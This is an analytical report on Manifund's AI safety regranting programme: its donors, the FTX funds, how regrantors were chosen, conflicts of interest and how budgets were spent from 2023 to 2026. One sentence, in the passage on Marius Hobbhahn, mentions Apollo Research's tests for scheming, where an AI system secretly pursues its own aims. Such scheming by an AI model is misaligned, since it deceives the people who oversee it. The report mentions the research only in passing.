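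Little else about D is public. A commenter on the launch post suggested chat channels between regrantors and their donors. Chen guessed that D had neither the time nor the interest, and thought weekly updates might work better. Abramovitch wrote in the same discussion that the cohort's focus on AI safety was "sort of what the donor wanted".

The small budgets came from Manifund's own funds, mainly an SFF grant. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, funds SFF, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of funders in the field. SFF had given the money as general support, so Manifund could have spent it on salaries or anything else within its mission. Manifund chose to spend it on regrantors.

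Commenters on the launch post argued about the $50,000 budgets held by Chen and Weinberg. One thought D was the person with standing to object, and one of Manifund's two staff wrote in the same discussion that they had told D in advance. But small budgets came mostly from SFF's money, so SFF had at least as much standing to object. It isn't known whether Manifund also told SFF.

### The FTX money

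Manifund also held money from the FTX Future Fund, which had given it $500,000 in 2022 to back the donations Manifold users made with play money. FTX then collapsed, owing its customers billions of dollars, so it was reasonable to ask whether FTX money funded the regrantors' budgets.

In the comments under the launch post, Manifund said it intended to fund regrants with the money from D and SFF. It described the Future Fund grant as "in a bit of limbo". It had spent about $120,000 of the grant on its original purpose and had about $380,000 left. Manifund called the ethical questions thorny and hoped to avoid them by raising money elsewhere, but it did not rule out using the remainder for another purpose. The Future Fund had separately invested $1 million, which never belonged to the charity, in the company Manifold. In return, Alameda, FTX's sister trading firm, received shares.

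The totals fit Manifund's answer. D and SFF supplied about $1.9 million, and regrantors directed about $1.92 million in 2023, so Manifund could fund the budgets without FTX money.

If nearly all of D's and SFF's money went to projects, something else must have covered Manifund's own costs. Manifold, later donors or the remaining Future Fund money may have helped. Manifund also earned interest on two $300,000 loans, one to Lightcone Infrastructure and one to AltX, Abramovitch's trading firm. It is unclear from Manifund's review which of these sources paid.

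### Did D renew?

At a midpoint review in September 2023, D thought the grants were somewhat better than initially expected. D was open to renewing for 2024, "pending other considerations" that Manifund didn't describe. Manifund is not known to have announced a renewal.

D seems to have renewed, at least in part. Hendrycks, Aschenbrenner and Gleave, all D's nominees, used up their 2023 budgets and then directed at least $550,000 between them in the 2024 round. The simplest explanation is that D kept funding them, but this is a guess, because Manifund could have found another donor who wanted to keep them. There is even less evidence for 2025. None of D's five nominees is on that year's list, but D could have given to the general pool or backed other people.

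### The $5 million request to Open Philanthropy

While D was reviewing the programme, Manifund was asking Open Philanthropy for $5 million in unrestricted money, more than twice what it had ever raised. By Manifund's count, it had raised about $2.4 million: $1.5 million from D, $0.5 million from the Future Fund and $0.4 million from SFF. It had committed about $0.8 million of that total. It wanted a budget of up to $10 million for the following year and planned to approach SFF again, along with Schmidt Ventures, Y Combinator and individual donors.

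Only part of the money would have gone to regranting. Manifund also wanted to hire a full-time grantmaker and run a larger trial of impact certificates. Its most ambitious idea was a yearly prize pool of over $1 million for AI safety work, in which investors would buy shares in the competing projects.

The request failed. Manifund's review lists Open Philanthropy among its unsuccessful pitches, along with an attempt to get regranting money from Lightspeed, a grant programme run by Lightcone. Open Philanthropy's reasons aren't public. Manifund still had two-thirds of its money uncommitted, so Open Philanthropy may have wanted to see how the first budgets turned out.

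### Was Coefficient Giving behind the 2024 programme?

A third-party wiki credits Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's later name, with funding the 2024 programme. This is unsupported and probably wrong.

Longterm Wiki's check of its 2024 record confirmed the programme's name and status but gave no evidence about a funder. Open Philanthropy had rejected Manifund's request months before the 2024 round began, and none of Manifund's known posts mentions a later grant from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy could have changed its mind or made an unpublicised grant, but the claim that it was a funder needs better evidence than a wiki entry.

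The confusion may have come from projects that both funders supported, such as Leech's survey. After Nanda's regrant, Chen mentioned the survey in a forum post, and according to Manifund this led Coefficient Giving to fund the rest. Coefficient Giving's money went to the survey itself, not to any regrantor's budget.

No donor to the 2024 pool has been named. D is the best candidate, for the reasons above, and SFF is another because it had already supported Manifund. There is no direct evidence that either contributed.

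### The 2025 donors

Manifund didn't name its 2025 donors either. A draft of the announcement describes the $2.25 million only as money raised "from donors", and the published version leaves those two words out.

Manifund wrote in its announcement that its donors weren't excited about paying for projects that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have funded, so Open Philanthropy probably wasn't a donor. The announcement also describes the choice of regrantors as one that "Manifund & our donors face", so at least some donors probably helped decide who got a budget.

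The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) is known to have used Manifund that year, but nothing shows that it paid into the 2025 regrantors' pool. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes AISTOF as making its own grants through Manifund. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager who founded AISTOF in 2023, isn't on the 2025 list of regrantors.

This also explains why some totals for Manifund are so much larger than the regranting figures. The same digest estimates that Manifund gave out $6 million in 2025, in 234 grants, and will give out about $6 million again in 2026. The 2025 regranting cycle accounts for only $2.0 million, over a slightly different period. Most of the rest must have come from donors and funds using the site for their own grants.

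Several facts are still undisclosed: who D is, whether D renewed, who gave in 2024 and 2025, how many donors there were and how much each gave. It also isn't known which of the later regrantors, if any, donors chose.

### What a donor can control

Donors can choose a regrantor themselves or leave that to Manifund, but they can't choose the grants. At launch, Manifund invited anyone who wanted to direct at least $100,000 that year to designate regrantors. By March 2025, it was offering to work on nominations with donors giving about $50,000 or more, according to its programme page.

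Once money is in a regrantor's budget, the donor cannot veto grants made from it. Manifund argues that a veto would require extra coordination from donors, regrantors and recipients without meaningfully improving the grants. A donor who disliked a regrantor's choices could still give to someone else the next time. This gives a one-time donor little control, but a large donor who might renew has much more influence, since regrantors and Manifund both have reason to keep that donor happy.

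In 2023 Manifund also offered to list some regrantors without giving them any money, so that they could raise budgets from the site's users. No regrantor is known to have raised a substantial budget this way.

### The 5% contribution

Manifund has described the contribution to its running costs in two ways. It mentions taking up to 5% of gifts to the general pool on its *Ways to give* page, but asks donors to add 5% on top in its 2025 announcement. The difference is small for the donor, but it changes how much of the advertised total reaches projects.

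Manifund could have raised money for its operations separately, but it prefers a fee because a fee shows whether donors think the work is worth paying for. If building the site, managing regrantors and processing grants adds less value than it costs, Manifund wants to know so that it can stop. This is reasonable, but the fee is a weaker test when general support from a funder like SFF can also cover those costs.

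An extra 5% on the full $2.25 million raised for 2025 would be $112,500. That could pay for about one member of staff, and *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists one for Manifund.

There is no evidence that D paid a 5% fee, and a fee is hard to reconcile with the total that regrantors directed in 2023. But it might also explain part of a gap in that year's figures. Taking $75,000 from D's $1.5 million would have left $1.425 million, close to the $1.4 million that Manifund later reported for the large pool.

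### Why small donors mostly ignored the budgets

The public added little to regrantors' budgets, though Manifund had hoped that good grants would encourage people to do so. In 2023 about 40 individuals gave $95,000 to projects posted on the site, and Manifund reported that individuals gave very little to budgets by comparison.

The largest individual donor of the year, Dylan Mavrides, gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, an independent AI safety researcher whom Abramovitch had also funded. Another donor, a former poker player named Anton, spent part of that summer studying how the site came across to small and medium donors. According to Manifund's newsletter, he interviewed donors and recipients and gave thousands of dollars of his own money to projects.

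Manifund hasn't fully explained why donors would choose a project over a regrantor's budget, but a few reasons seem likely. Donors can see on a project page what their money will buy, whereas the use of a gift to a budget depends on the regrantor's future judgement. Donors also can't take that gift back, according to a notice on Neel Nanda's Manifund profile page. And people who enjoy browsing proposals may not want to delegate the choice. Manifund advises donors not to give through regranting if they have strong views on particular projects and time to evaluate them.

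The budgets also weren't obviously short of money. Until the last weeks of 2023, Manifund expected much of the large pool to go unspent. Adding $500 to a budget with hundreds of thousands of dollars left would have changed very little, but it could matter to a small project still short of its target.

Manifund has since aimed its appeals at richer donors. Its 2025 announcement describes a good fit as someone who is "earning to give" (working in a well-paid job in order to donate), gives at least $50,000 a year, and worries about AI but has little time to study the field. Manifund had already said in its 2023 review that it wanted to attract technology founders and traders, but admitted that it hadn't yet made a serious attempt.

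### Public grants, private donors

Manifund names nearly everyone involved in a grant except the donor. Chen wrote under the launch post that in an ideal world almost no information would be private, apart from things like bomb-making instructions, though he put the chance that Manifund would change course within a year at about 30%.

Manifund argues that publishing grants builds trust, shows applicants what funders want and lets new grantmakers develop a public record. It also hopes to pressure other funders to be more open. It has said much less about why donors should be able to stay anonymous.

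There are decent reasons to keep donors anonymous, though. Known donors attract requests for money, and they delegate partly to avoid those requests. Some might not give if Manifund had to name them. Readers can also judge a grant from the regrantor's explanation without knowing who paid, especially since the donor couldn't veto the grant.

The main argument against anonymity is that nobody outside Manifund can check for conflicts of interest. Three of the five large regrantors in 2023 worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, and D had nominated them. There is no sign that D had a financial stake in either company, or ties to any of the organisations that received grants, but outsiders can't rule this out from the public record. The FTX collapse had also just shown recipients that the origin of a donor's money can cause them problems later. When the donor is anonymous, they have to rely on Manifund's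 checks.

Manifund could meet most of these objections without naming the donors. It could publish how many donors gave to each pool, roughly how much they gave, which regrantors they nominated and whether they hold shares in AI companies.

### Raising money for 2026

For 2026, Manifund set a minimum of $2 million and a target of $5 million. The starting budgets it proposed for 35 regrantors under the $5 million plan add up to $4 million. The other $1 million would presumably pay for top-ups, which Manifund had promised under the $2 million plan.

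Manifund expected much of the new money in AI safety to come from people at Anthropic and OpenAI. It wrote that many of its best regrantors had been AI company employees who had good taste but little money to spend, and that this was changing. It therefore wanted to ask such employees to pay for part of their own budgets, an idea it had tried with a programme of very small grants run by the AI researcher Leo Gao. Manifund also acknowledged that some people on its list of those it would like as regrantors might have earned enough not to need its money, including Nanda, who had the largest listed budget in 2025.

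People with at least $50,000 to give in 2026 could also join as fully self-funded regrantors. They would choose their own grants, and Manifund would handle the agreements and payments. This is most useful to people who keep their charitable money in a donor-advised fund, an account that gives the donor a tax deduction up front and pays out to charities over time. Most of these funds only give to established charities, so they can't easily support an independent researcher or a new group.

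Manifund can also use a donor's money for investments and loans. As examples of what self-funded regrantors could do, it lists three deals that AISTOF has arranged: a $400,000 investment in Equistamp, a $350,000 investment in Seldon and a $400,000 loan to Ink & Switch. The deals total $1.15 million, more than half of what all the regrantors together gave away in the 2025 cycle.

If regrantors funded their own budgets, this would partly solve the problem of anonymous donors, because Manifund normally publishes the regrantor's name with each grant. But future budgets would be harder to compare with those of 2023 to 2025, because the size of a self-funded budget depends on how much money the regrantor has to give rather than on how much other people trust their judgement.

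## How were regrantors chosen, and was the choice fair?

A donor nominated some of Manifund's regrantors, the staff picked others, and a few people applied. Manifund has never published the scores or discussions behind a choice, so outsiders can judge only from the criteria it announced, the people who got budgets, and what critics and staff wrote in public. On that evidence, Manifund was fairly frank about how it chose, but it relied heavily on its existing network and gave its own two staff members more money than they needed to test the site.

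### Nomination, staff choice and applications

D nominated the five large regrantors of 2023, and Manifund's staff chose the small ones, as Manifund confirmed in reply to a LessWrong reader. D's reasons aren't public. In its review of the year, Manifund described D's choices as very well-credentialed people with great judgement, and no more exact criterion is known.

The staff took more chances, and they seem to have considered forecasting records. Abramovitch commented on the launch post that he thought Manifund had picked him for his forecasting on Manifold, where Becker also had an excellent record. Anyone with time can build such a record in public, even without contacts in AI safety. But choosing regrantors this way only helps people who bet on Manifold, which Chen co-founded.

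Manifund was short of money for budgets, and gave them straight away to only two of the first week's 15 applicants, Araujo and Becker. It later accepted Kidd and Sempere, who may have been among the four others it had shortlisted. It never published the total number of applications for the year.

Two of the four regrantors who had applied, Becker and Kidd, were still on the January 2026 list, compared with only one of the other 12 in Manifund's 2023 review. These are tiny numbers, and staying in the programme doesn't prove that someone made good grants, but the difference is a reason to keep applications open.

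Personal connections still counted. When Chen announced Becker's budget in the newsletter, he praised Becker's "extensive set of EA connections" and his karaoke voice as well as his projects and forecasting.

People could still apply in 2025, but Manifund hasn't published which members of that cohort applied, which it invited and which a donor nominated.

### Betting on beginners

Manifund's "hits-based delegating" meant betting on people with little or no record as grantmakers. This is less expensive than it sounds, because an inactive regrantor leaves money in the pool for someone else, whereas a failed project has usually spent its grant. An active regrantor with poor judgement is more costly, and could waste up to $50,000 in the small tier.

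In its 2026 fundraising post, Manifund gave another argument for using many part-time regrantors, claiming that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. Most people in the field know of a few good projects that nobody else has noticed, and a professional who has already funded the best applications is choosing among weaker ones. If that's right, Manifund needs to find people who each know of different projects, and they don't need exceptional judgement.

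Manifund's fundraising post describes past regrantors as a mix of well-known people and promising people who were less connected. Its main evidence that choosing less connected people worked is Becker, who became a regrantor in 2023, joined METR's technical staff in 2025 and co-wrote some of METR's most-discussed work.

He is a weaker example than Manifund suggests. He was new to grantmaking but hardly an outsider, as Chen's remark about his connections shows. He might also have had the same career without a budget. Manifund picked him as its example after seeing how things turned out, and hasn't published a similar account of every first-time regrantor.

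### Four criteria for 2025

Manifund set out its criteria most fully when it announced the 2025 programme. It wanted regrantors with good taste in projects and people, which it compared to the skill of an angel investor, who funds start-ups at the very beginning. A good candidate had a record of being "early and right" about things that others undervalued. Manifund also compared regranting to hiring and advised funding people more than ideas.

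Manifund also asked regrantors to spend at least five hours a month talking to recipients and writing up grants. It preferred people whose jobs already brought them leads, and thought managers were more likely than researchers to have such jobs.

Manifund also wanted new regrantors to reach projects that other funders would miss. It considered coverage of places (the Bay Area, Washington, London and China), subjects, types of organisation and the competing AI companies.

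Finally, regrantors weren't supposed to have easy access to other funding. If someone already makes grants for a foundation, or can recommend projects to rich donors, the good projects they find will probably get money anyway, so Manifund mostly didn't invite existing grantmakers.

The four criteria are hard to satisfy at once. People show taste by having found good projects before, which is much easier for those with good connections, but coverage and the funding criterion favour people without them. Manifund gave no weights for the criteria, so it could have justified a wide range of choices.

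Chen mentioned another consideration, not among the four, in a note to Richardson's review of past grants, published the same spring. He wrote that having famous people in the programme makes fundraising easier and makes the programme seem more legitimate. He didn't want to give this too much weight, because Manifund also needs regrantors who will make good grants. A small charity can reasonably want well-known names, but fame is a poor guide to whether someone will make good grants, and choosing people for it favours those who already have influence.

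### The exception for O'Gara

Aidan O'Gara didn't meet the funding criterion, because he already made grants at Longview. Manifund gave three reasons for inviting him anyway:

- He could use a Manifund budget for grants that Longview might be unwilling to endorse publicly.
- He could make small grants quickly, whereas Longview rarely considered anything under $200,000.
- Grantmaking may improve with practice, in which case an experienced grantmaker would do more with the same money.

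The strongest argument is about grant size. Manifund had promised each of its first ten regrantors at least $100,000, which was half the smallest grant that Longview would normally consider. Unless O'Gara got far more than $100,000, he could hardly have duplicated his employer's usual grants.

The point about public endorsement is also reasonable, but Manifund publishes regrantors' names, so O'Gara would have had to put his own name to anything Longview wanted to avoid. The argument from practice is too broad because it applies to every professional grantmaker, and Manifund had just explained why it mostly didn't invite them.

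O'Gara made no grants in the 2025 cycle, so the exception was never tested.

### Recipients who became regrantors

Many of the 2025 regrantors had first received money through Manifund, either personally or through the organisations where they worked.

| Regrantor | Earlier money | Who gave it | Budget in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethan Perez | $400,000 for projects he mentored | Aschenbrenner | $125,000 |
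| Marius Hobbhahn | $335,000 to Apollo Research | Hume, Hubinger and Abramovitch | $100,000 |
| Tamay Besiroglu | $200,000 to Epoch AI | Aschenbrenner | $100,000 |
| Lisa Thiergart | Unknown amount, while at MIRI | Unknown | $100,000 |
| Gavin Leech | $9,000 for his survey | Nanda and Kidd | $150,000 |

MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. Kidd could arguably be on this list too, since Hume gave MATS $150,000 in 2023, but it isn't clear whether that was before or after Kidd got his own budget.

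Manifund compares these regrantors to founders who sell a start-up and then invest in new ones, and it sees a budget as a kind of reward for good past work. The practical advantage is that Manifund has seen them work and they know what it's like to need a grant.

The comparison with founders is limited, because a founder who sells a company has convinced customers and a buyer, while someone with a grant may have convinced only one regrantor. In Besiroglu's case, the grant to Epoch paid for a confidential pilot, so outsiders couldn't check the result. Richardson called it a poor fit for regranting in a post that also mentioned Manifund's invitation to Besiroglu. Manifund probably invited Besiroglu mainly because of his public record at Epoch.

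Manifund had more evidence to judge Hobbhahn by. Hume said in 2023 that Hobbhahn's research as a MATS trainee had helped inform the strategy of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Hobbhahn had then co-founded Apollo, which Manifund credits with the first empirical tests for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims.

This way of recruiting could lead regrantors to fund one another's organisations. Manifund's grant data contain one clear case from the 2025 cycle. In May, Nanda, Kidd and Chen each gave about $5,000 to the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop. Larsen, a regrantor in the same cohort, worked at the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario. The three grants came to less than 1% of the cycle's total. There may be other cases, because a project's title doesn't always identify the people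 behind it.

### The staff budgets

Chen and Weinberg had been married for about a month when Manifund announced that each had a $50,000 budget. The launch post didn't mention the marriage. An anonymous commenter, who thought the two were only dating, asked whether Manifund was handing out privileges to friends, and pointed out that Weinberg had no record as a grantmaker.

Chen first answered by explaining how Weinberg came to work for Manifund. In early 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander had asked Manifold to build a site for a round of small forecasting grants, and Manifold's existing team was busy. Chen, who had seen Weinberg's programming work, consulted Alexander and the charity's board of advisers, hired her for six weeks and later made the job full-time. This is a good defence of hiring her as a programmer, but it doesn't explain why she should also give away $50,000.

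Chen argued that this required the staff to use their own product. Weinberg agreed with much of the criticism. She wrote that she wasn't qualified to be a grantmaker in the usual sense, and that she had at first told Chen she didn't want the budget. But she wrote nearly all the site's code, and making grants had already led her to change the questions regrantors answer in their explanations, how recipients set funding targets and how the site displayed projects that still needed money. It also gave her a better idea of what it was like to look for projects and explain a grant in public.

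She was probably right that she needed real money. One commenter, an experienced grantmaker, argued that applicants would see a $50 grant or a pretend budget as a favour to the tester and might behave differently. But the same commenter thought $5,000 or $10,000 could be enough. Another commenter proposed $10,000, with each grant a fifth as large.

Chen's reply that $10,000 was about one grant doesn't fit his own record very well. In July 2023 he gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, which later built widely used tools for studying AI models, and his 30 grants in the 2025 cycle averaged about $3,000. With $10,000 he could have made several grants of that size and used every part of the site. Weinberg's first two grants totaled $15,500, so she would have needed either a bit more than $10,000 or a smaller first grant.

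Weinberg also argued that her budget would otherwise have sat in a bank account. That may have been true at the launch, but a week later Manifund had a waiting list of people it wanted as regrantors and no money for them. The two staff budgets could have funded two of them.

Chen added that staff at effective altruism funders normally make the grants. That's true, but Manifund was asking donors to believe that outside experts would choose better grants than a central staff would.

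The critics were right about the amount, and Manifund was right that its staff had to make some real grants. Chen should also have disclosed the marriage in the launch post, when readers first saw the names. This doesn't mean the grants were bad. Weinberg was one of the four regrantors who gave the research group Timaeus its first funding, which Manifund considers its best regrant. But Hubinger gave first, and Manifund says Weinberg and Kidd added money because of his endorsement, so the grant is better evidence of Hubinger's judgement than of Weinberg's.

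### Hendrycks and AI Frontiers

Hendrycks had a larger conflict of interest, which got much less public attention. He gave $250,000, two and a half times the combined staff budgets, to a publication run by his own organisation. He was also advising the publication and later became its editor-in-chief.

Richardson thought the money was reasonably spent but doubted that it was a good use of regranting. Donors who value the Center for AI Safety's work can give to it directly, and those who trust Hendrycks to find good work elsewhere gain little when he funds his own project. Richardson didn't want to forbid such grants, but he thought they deserved extra scepticism.

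Hendrycks objected to his grant being listed among the poor fits. He noted that AI Frontiers had been out for only a couple of weeks, and suggested his earlier grant for the WMDP benchmark as a better example because it had similar characteristics and more time to prove itself. His complaint about judging the publication early is fair, but Richardson's objection would hold even if AI Frontiers became a great success.

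Manifund's March 2025 rules allow grants like this after a more rigorous check. Nobody outside Manifund knows what the check involves or whether Hendrycks's grant went through it.

Smaller overlaps are common and harder to object to. In May 2026 Nanda gave about $19,000 to the project "MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning", presumably run by researchers he was mentoring. Manifund praises him for finding grants through his mentoring. A mentor knows a young researcher's work better than almost anyone but is also likely to be fond of them. Regranting depends on donors accepting both.

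### Too many people from the Bay Area

The other big complaint in 2023 was that the regrantors were too alike. One commenter saw nobody from Africa or Latin America and few people from Asia, and asked for more women, more people trained in the humanities and social sciences, and perhaps a sceptic who would fund criticism of the movement's own ideas. Part of the argument was that regranting is supposed to find projects that central funders miss, and people who share the same friends tend to find the same projects.

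Manifund mostly agreed, and one of its staff called the cohort "extremely US/Bay Area-centric". Weinberg wrote that she was disappointed not to have more regrantors from the UK, and attributed this to Manifund being based in San Francisco and knowing more people there. When another commenter asked, apparently as a joke, whether Manifund should recruit Trump supporters and people without degrees, Chen answered that he would actually love to find some.

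Abramovitch disagreed, writing that living in Latin America had "basically no effect" on what he funded. He thought Manifund should look for people who know about different opportunities and think differently about the long-term future.

By 2025, London was better represented, since Nanda worked for Google DeepMind and Hobbhahn for Apollo, both of which started there. But several of the other regrantors worked for METR, MATS, Constellation and Mechanize, which are all in the Bay Area. No regrantor is known to have been based in China, although Manifund had said it wanted to cover the country. At least three of the 13 people on the January 2026 list were women, compared with two of the 16 regrantors in the 2023 review.

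Chen wrote in 2025 that Manifund was diversifying, with more regrantors, more fields and smaller budgets. The 2025 list had fewer names than the 2023 list, so "more regrantors" could be true only in comparison with 2024. Later regrantors did bring in some other fields.

Regrantors did fund work beyond the places where they lived. According to Manifund's grant data, the 2025 cycle included $150,000 for Lyptus Research in Sydney, about $12,000 for an AI governance exchange focused on China, and about $5,000 each for a German AI safety group and for travel to New Zealand's first AI safety conference. The Lyptus grant supports Abramovitch's argument, because a regrantor didn't have to live in Australia to fund a group there. But Becker wrote that colleagues had strongly influenced his view of Lyptus, so a group whose founders didn't know him or his colleagues might not have got the money.

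The same data partly support the critics. Four or more regrantors backed each of six projects: Forethought, Lightcone, Apart Research, AI Digest, Transluce and a very small experiment on reducing the need for sleep. Together, these projects received about $750,000, more than a third of the cycle's money. Some of the regrantors may have coordinated, and a good project can attract several people independently. Even so, a more varied group would probably have agreed less often.

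The 2025 cohort was a bit less narrow than the first, but Manifund hadn't solved the problem it admitted to in 2023.

### How the 2026 list changes the criteria

In 2026 Manifund published a list of 34 people it would like as regrantors, 15 of whom had already held budgets. Many on the list had agreed, but Manifund didn't yet know whether others were interested.

The new criteria are looser. Manifund wants taste, hustle and "dealflow" (a steady supply of promising projects), but a candidate needs only one of the three. It would still like candidates to give five hours a month, though it will consider very busy people who come across good opportunities through their jobs. It doesn't mind if a candidate is controversial. Coverage is no longer a criterion, but Manifund still wants people with different networks.

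Manifund's view of professional grantmakers has changed the most. It now says it is excited to invite grantmakers from Coefficient Giving, Longview and Macroscopic, another funder in the field. It gives much the same reasons as it did for O'Gara, saying that even professionals come across projects that are too small, too odd or off-topic for their employers.

Oscar Delaney, who works on AI policy grants at Macroscopic, is the only person on Manifund's list described as a current professional grantmaker. Manifund says it still leaned towards people with fewer other ways to give, and notes that the list has little overlap with the evaluators for Lightcone Commons, a new platform where donors coordinate their giving. Oliver Habryka, who launched that platform, is on the list, however. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), by the 2023 regrantor Zvi Mowshowitz, explains that evaluators there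 estimate how valuable extra money would be to each applicant, and donors decide whose estimates to follow. The first round is expected to give out about $20 million.

If it raises $2 million, Manifund would like to give $50,000 to each of the 34 people on the list, for a total of $1.7 million. In its earlier fundraising post, it had planned to use the same sum for 10 to 15 regrantors, starting with $100,000 each. Spreading the money more widely suits the original idea of betting on many people, and it puts less money at risk on each doubtful choice.

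Several people on the list already had ties to Manifund. Manifund chose four founders and researchers, including Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus and Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, partly because they had done well with early Manifund grants. It credits Linchuan Zhang, a former LTFF fund manager, with an early grant to Manifold, and admits it may be biased on this point. Weinberg is also on the list, and this time her entry mentions that she is married to Chen. She no longer works for Manifund, so she wouldn't need a budget to test the site, and the case for her now rests on her earlier grants.

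Manifund lists only one person, Noah Birnbaum, in the category for people with interesting networks. He is a college student on leave to work at Constellation, and Manifund wants him because he might influence the careers of promising young people. It concedes that the list could use more candidates who would widen its network. At least four of the 34 people on the list are women, a smaller share than in the 2025 cohort.

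People with at least $50,000 to give can also become regrantors by funding their own grants. Manifund is especially keen to hear from people whose networks other funders don't cover well. Self-funding favors wealthy people, but these regrantors don't take a budget away from anyone else, so there is less reason to worry about whether Manifund chose them fairly.

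## How much of the budgets was spent, and by whom?

By July 2026 Manifund's regrantors had sent $5.1 million to projects, nearly everything Manifund had put into the programme. But one regrantor with a large budget used less than a tenth of it in 2023. In the 2025 cycle, three regrantors directed just over half of the money, and two others with listed budgets gave nothing.

Each regrantor's page on Manifund's site lists the payments into their account and the grants out of it. The entries have only approximate dates, such as "7 months ago", but most of the recent ones match a dated grant on Manifund's dashboard.

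### Budgets without enough money behind them

If all five large regrantors of 2023 had the maximum budget of $400,000, their budgets totaled $2 million. The pool held only $1.4 million, so Manifund was counting on them to leave at least 30% unspent.

Most of the unused money was probably Gleave's. His account received the full $400,000 in 2023. He gave $10,530 for introductory materials on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn, and $25,000 for research on finding circuits inside AI models. The other $364,470 went back to Manifund in about April 2024. That amount is about three-fifths of the $600,000 gap between the five maximum budgets and the pool.

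Manifund's review gave a different impression, counting Gleave, Hendrycks and Hubinger among the regrantors who used up their budgets at the end of the year. Gleave's account still showed more than $360,000, but Manifund also reported that all of the large pool had gone to projects, so there was probably no money left to cover that balance.

If the whole $1.4 million was spent, Hendrycks, Hubinger and Hume gave about $965,000 between them. Aschenbrenner gave $400,000, and Gleave's two grants make up the rest.

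In the small tier, Becker and Kidd each used their entire $50,000, according to their account pages. Manifund's page for Abramovitch lists eight grants from 2023 worth about $99,000, nearly all of his increased budget. Together, the three gave about half of the $400,000 that Manifund had for small regrantors. That left enough for the other eight to use only about half of their combined budgets, unless Manifund paid for Abramovitch's increase from elsewhere.

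### The rush at the end of 2023

When late recommendations exceeded the pool, Manifund refused two grants. It apologised for this in its review, since the applicants might reasonably have expected to be paid.

An expiry date encourages this sort of rush. Early on, a regrantor has good reason to hold money back, because a better project may appear or another funder may pay for the current one, but by the last week there is no reason to wait. Manifund thought it unlikely that the best opportunities had all appeared at the end of the year, and concluded that regrantors should have made some of these grants sooner or found slightly better ones. It didn't want to reward people for waiting until a week before their budgets expired.

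The shared deadline also made overbooking riskier. Airlines can overbook because passengers miss flights for unrelated reasons, but the budgets of Manifund's large regrantors all expired on the same date, so several tried to spend at once. The balances shown in their accounts overlapped, so a grant by one regrantor could use up money that another still expected to spend.

Manifund could have shown everyone how much was left in the pool. This would have prevented some false promises, though it might have started the rush earlier.

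Regrantors also waited for one another. In a note to Richardson's review, Chen recalled a "regrantor game of chicken" over organisations such as Timaeus and Apollo, which everyone thought were obviously good, though it wasn't clear whose budget the money should come from. Waiting can make sense. Abramovitch ruled out another grant to the Timaeus team for the time being after hearing that SFF had given it $500,000, which left him more for projects without a large funder.

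Abramovitch spent the last of his budget on a $16,650 grant for experiments on how to present effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the long-term future matters greatly. He explained that he hadn't known how to spread his money over the months or whether he would get more, so he gave what he had left to the project he thought best.

### Why the large regrantors made fewer grants

In 2023 the five large regrantors initiated 5 grants and supported 15, while the eleven small regrantors initiated 11 and supported 41. Both tiers initiated an average of one grant per person. The large regrantors supported somewhat fewer grants per person, 3.0 compared with 3.7.

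The large tier's average depends heavily on Hubinger. Manifund counted nine grants by him, all in technical AI safety. If its figure of 15 includes grants that the tier's regrantors initiated, the other four large regrantors may have supported as few as six projects that he didn't. Manifund doesn't define "supported", so the number could be higher.

Manifund's explanation was that D had picked very busy people, and that $400,000 wasn't enough to justify spending much of their time looking for projects. The first reason is more convincing. A $50,000 budget justifies even less time, yet the regrantors with small budgets were more active. They may have had more to gain, because a newcomer could use a small budget to build a reputation as a grantmaker, whereas people like Hendrycks and Aschenbrenner already had reputations.

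Regrantors generally preferred to spend on projects they had initiated, according to Manifund. But they initiated only 16 grants, compared with the 54 that Manifund recorded across all its 2023 grant programmes. Even active regrantors rarely initiated projects, possibly because starting one takes more work than adding money to someone else's.

### Money left over from 2024

The account pages fill some of the gaps in the 2024 record. They show that Nanda and Kidd each received $250,000 that year, and that Gleave received $225,000 when his old balance was returned.

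By the end of March 2025, they had spent very different shares of these budgets. Nanda had given about $118,000, a little under half. Kidd had given about $168,000, or two-thirds, and Gleave at least $202,000, about nine-tenths. Nanda's largest grant was $55,000 for independent research on sparse autoencoders, tools for breaking down a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Roughly half of Gleave's total went to SaferAI.

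The five regrantors' total is about $940,000 of the round's roughly $1.2 million, including Hendrycks's $250,000 for AI Frontiers and Aschenbrenner's $200,000 for Epoch. Hendrycks's WMDP grant from January 2024 may account for much of the rest.

Becker seems not to have taken part in the round. Manifund praised him in 2026 as an enthusiastic regrantor in every year of the programme, but his account shows no new budget in 2024 and no grants between about the start of that year and July 2025. Hubinger must therefore have been the regrantor still funding ChinaTalk in August 2024.

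Nanda began the 2025 cycle with about $133,000 left over and Kidd with about $83,000. Manifund had evidently let them keep their unspent money, so neither had to rush to spend it the way the large regrantors did at the end of 2023.

### The 2025 cycle by regrantor

Fourteen people made the 146 grants listed on Manifund's dashboard for the cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026. The dashboard rounds most amounts to the nearest $1,000. The totals below use exact amounts from the account pages of Nanda, Becker, Kidd and Abramovitch.

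| Regrantor | Grants | Amount given | Listed budget, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | 22 | $448,000 | $350,000 |
| Joel Becker | 11 | $350,000 | $200,000 |
| Ryan Kidd | 38 | $213,000 | $100,000 |
| Gavin Leech | 9 | $167,000 | $150,000 |
| Richard Ngo | 3 | $120,000 | $125,000 |
| Ethan Perez | 2 | $110,000 | $125,000 |
| Alexandra Bates | 2 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Thomas Larsen | 5 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
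| Lauren Mangla | 4 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Marcus Abramovitch | 7 | $94,000 | $100,000 |
| Austin Chen | 30 | $92,000 | Not on the list |
| Marius Hobbhahn | 10 | $83,000 | $100,000 |
| Tamay Besiroglu | 0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Lisa Thiergart | 0 | $0 | $100,000 |

Sempere and Freeman made the other three grants, totaling $200. All the grants together come to about $1.98 million, which rounds to the dashboard's $2.0 million.

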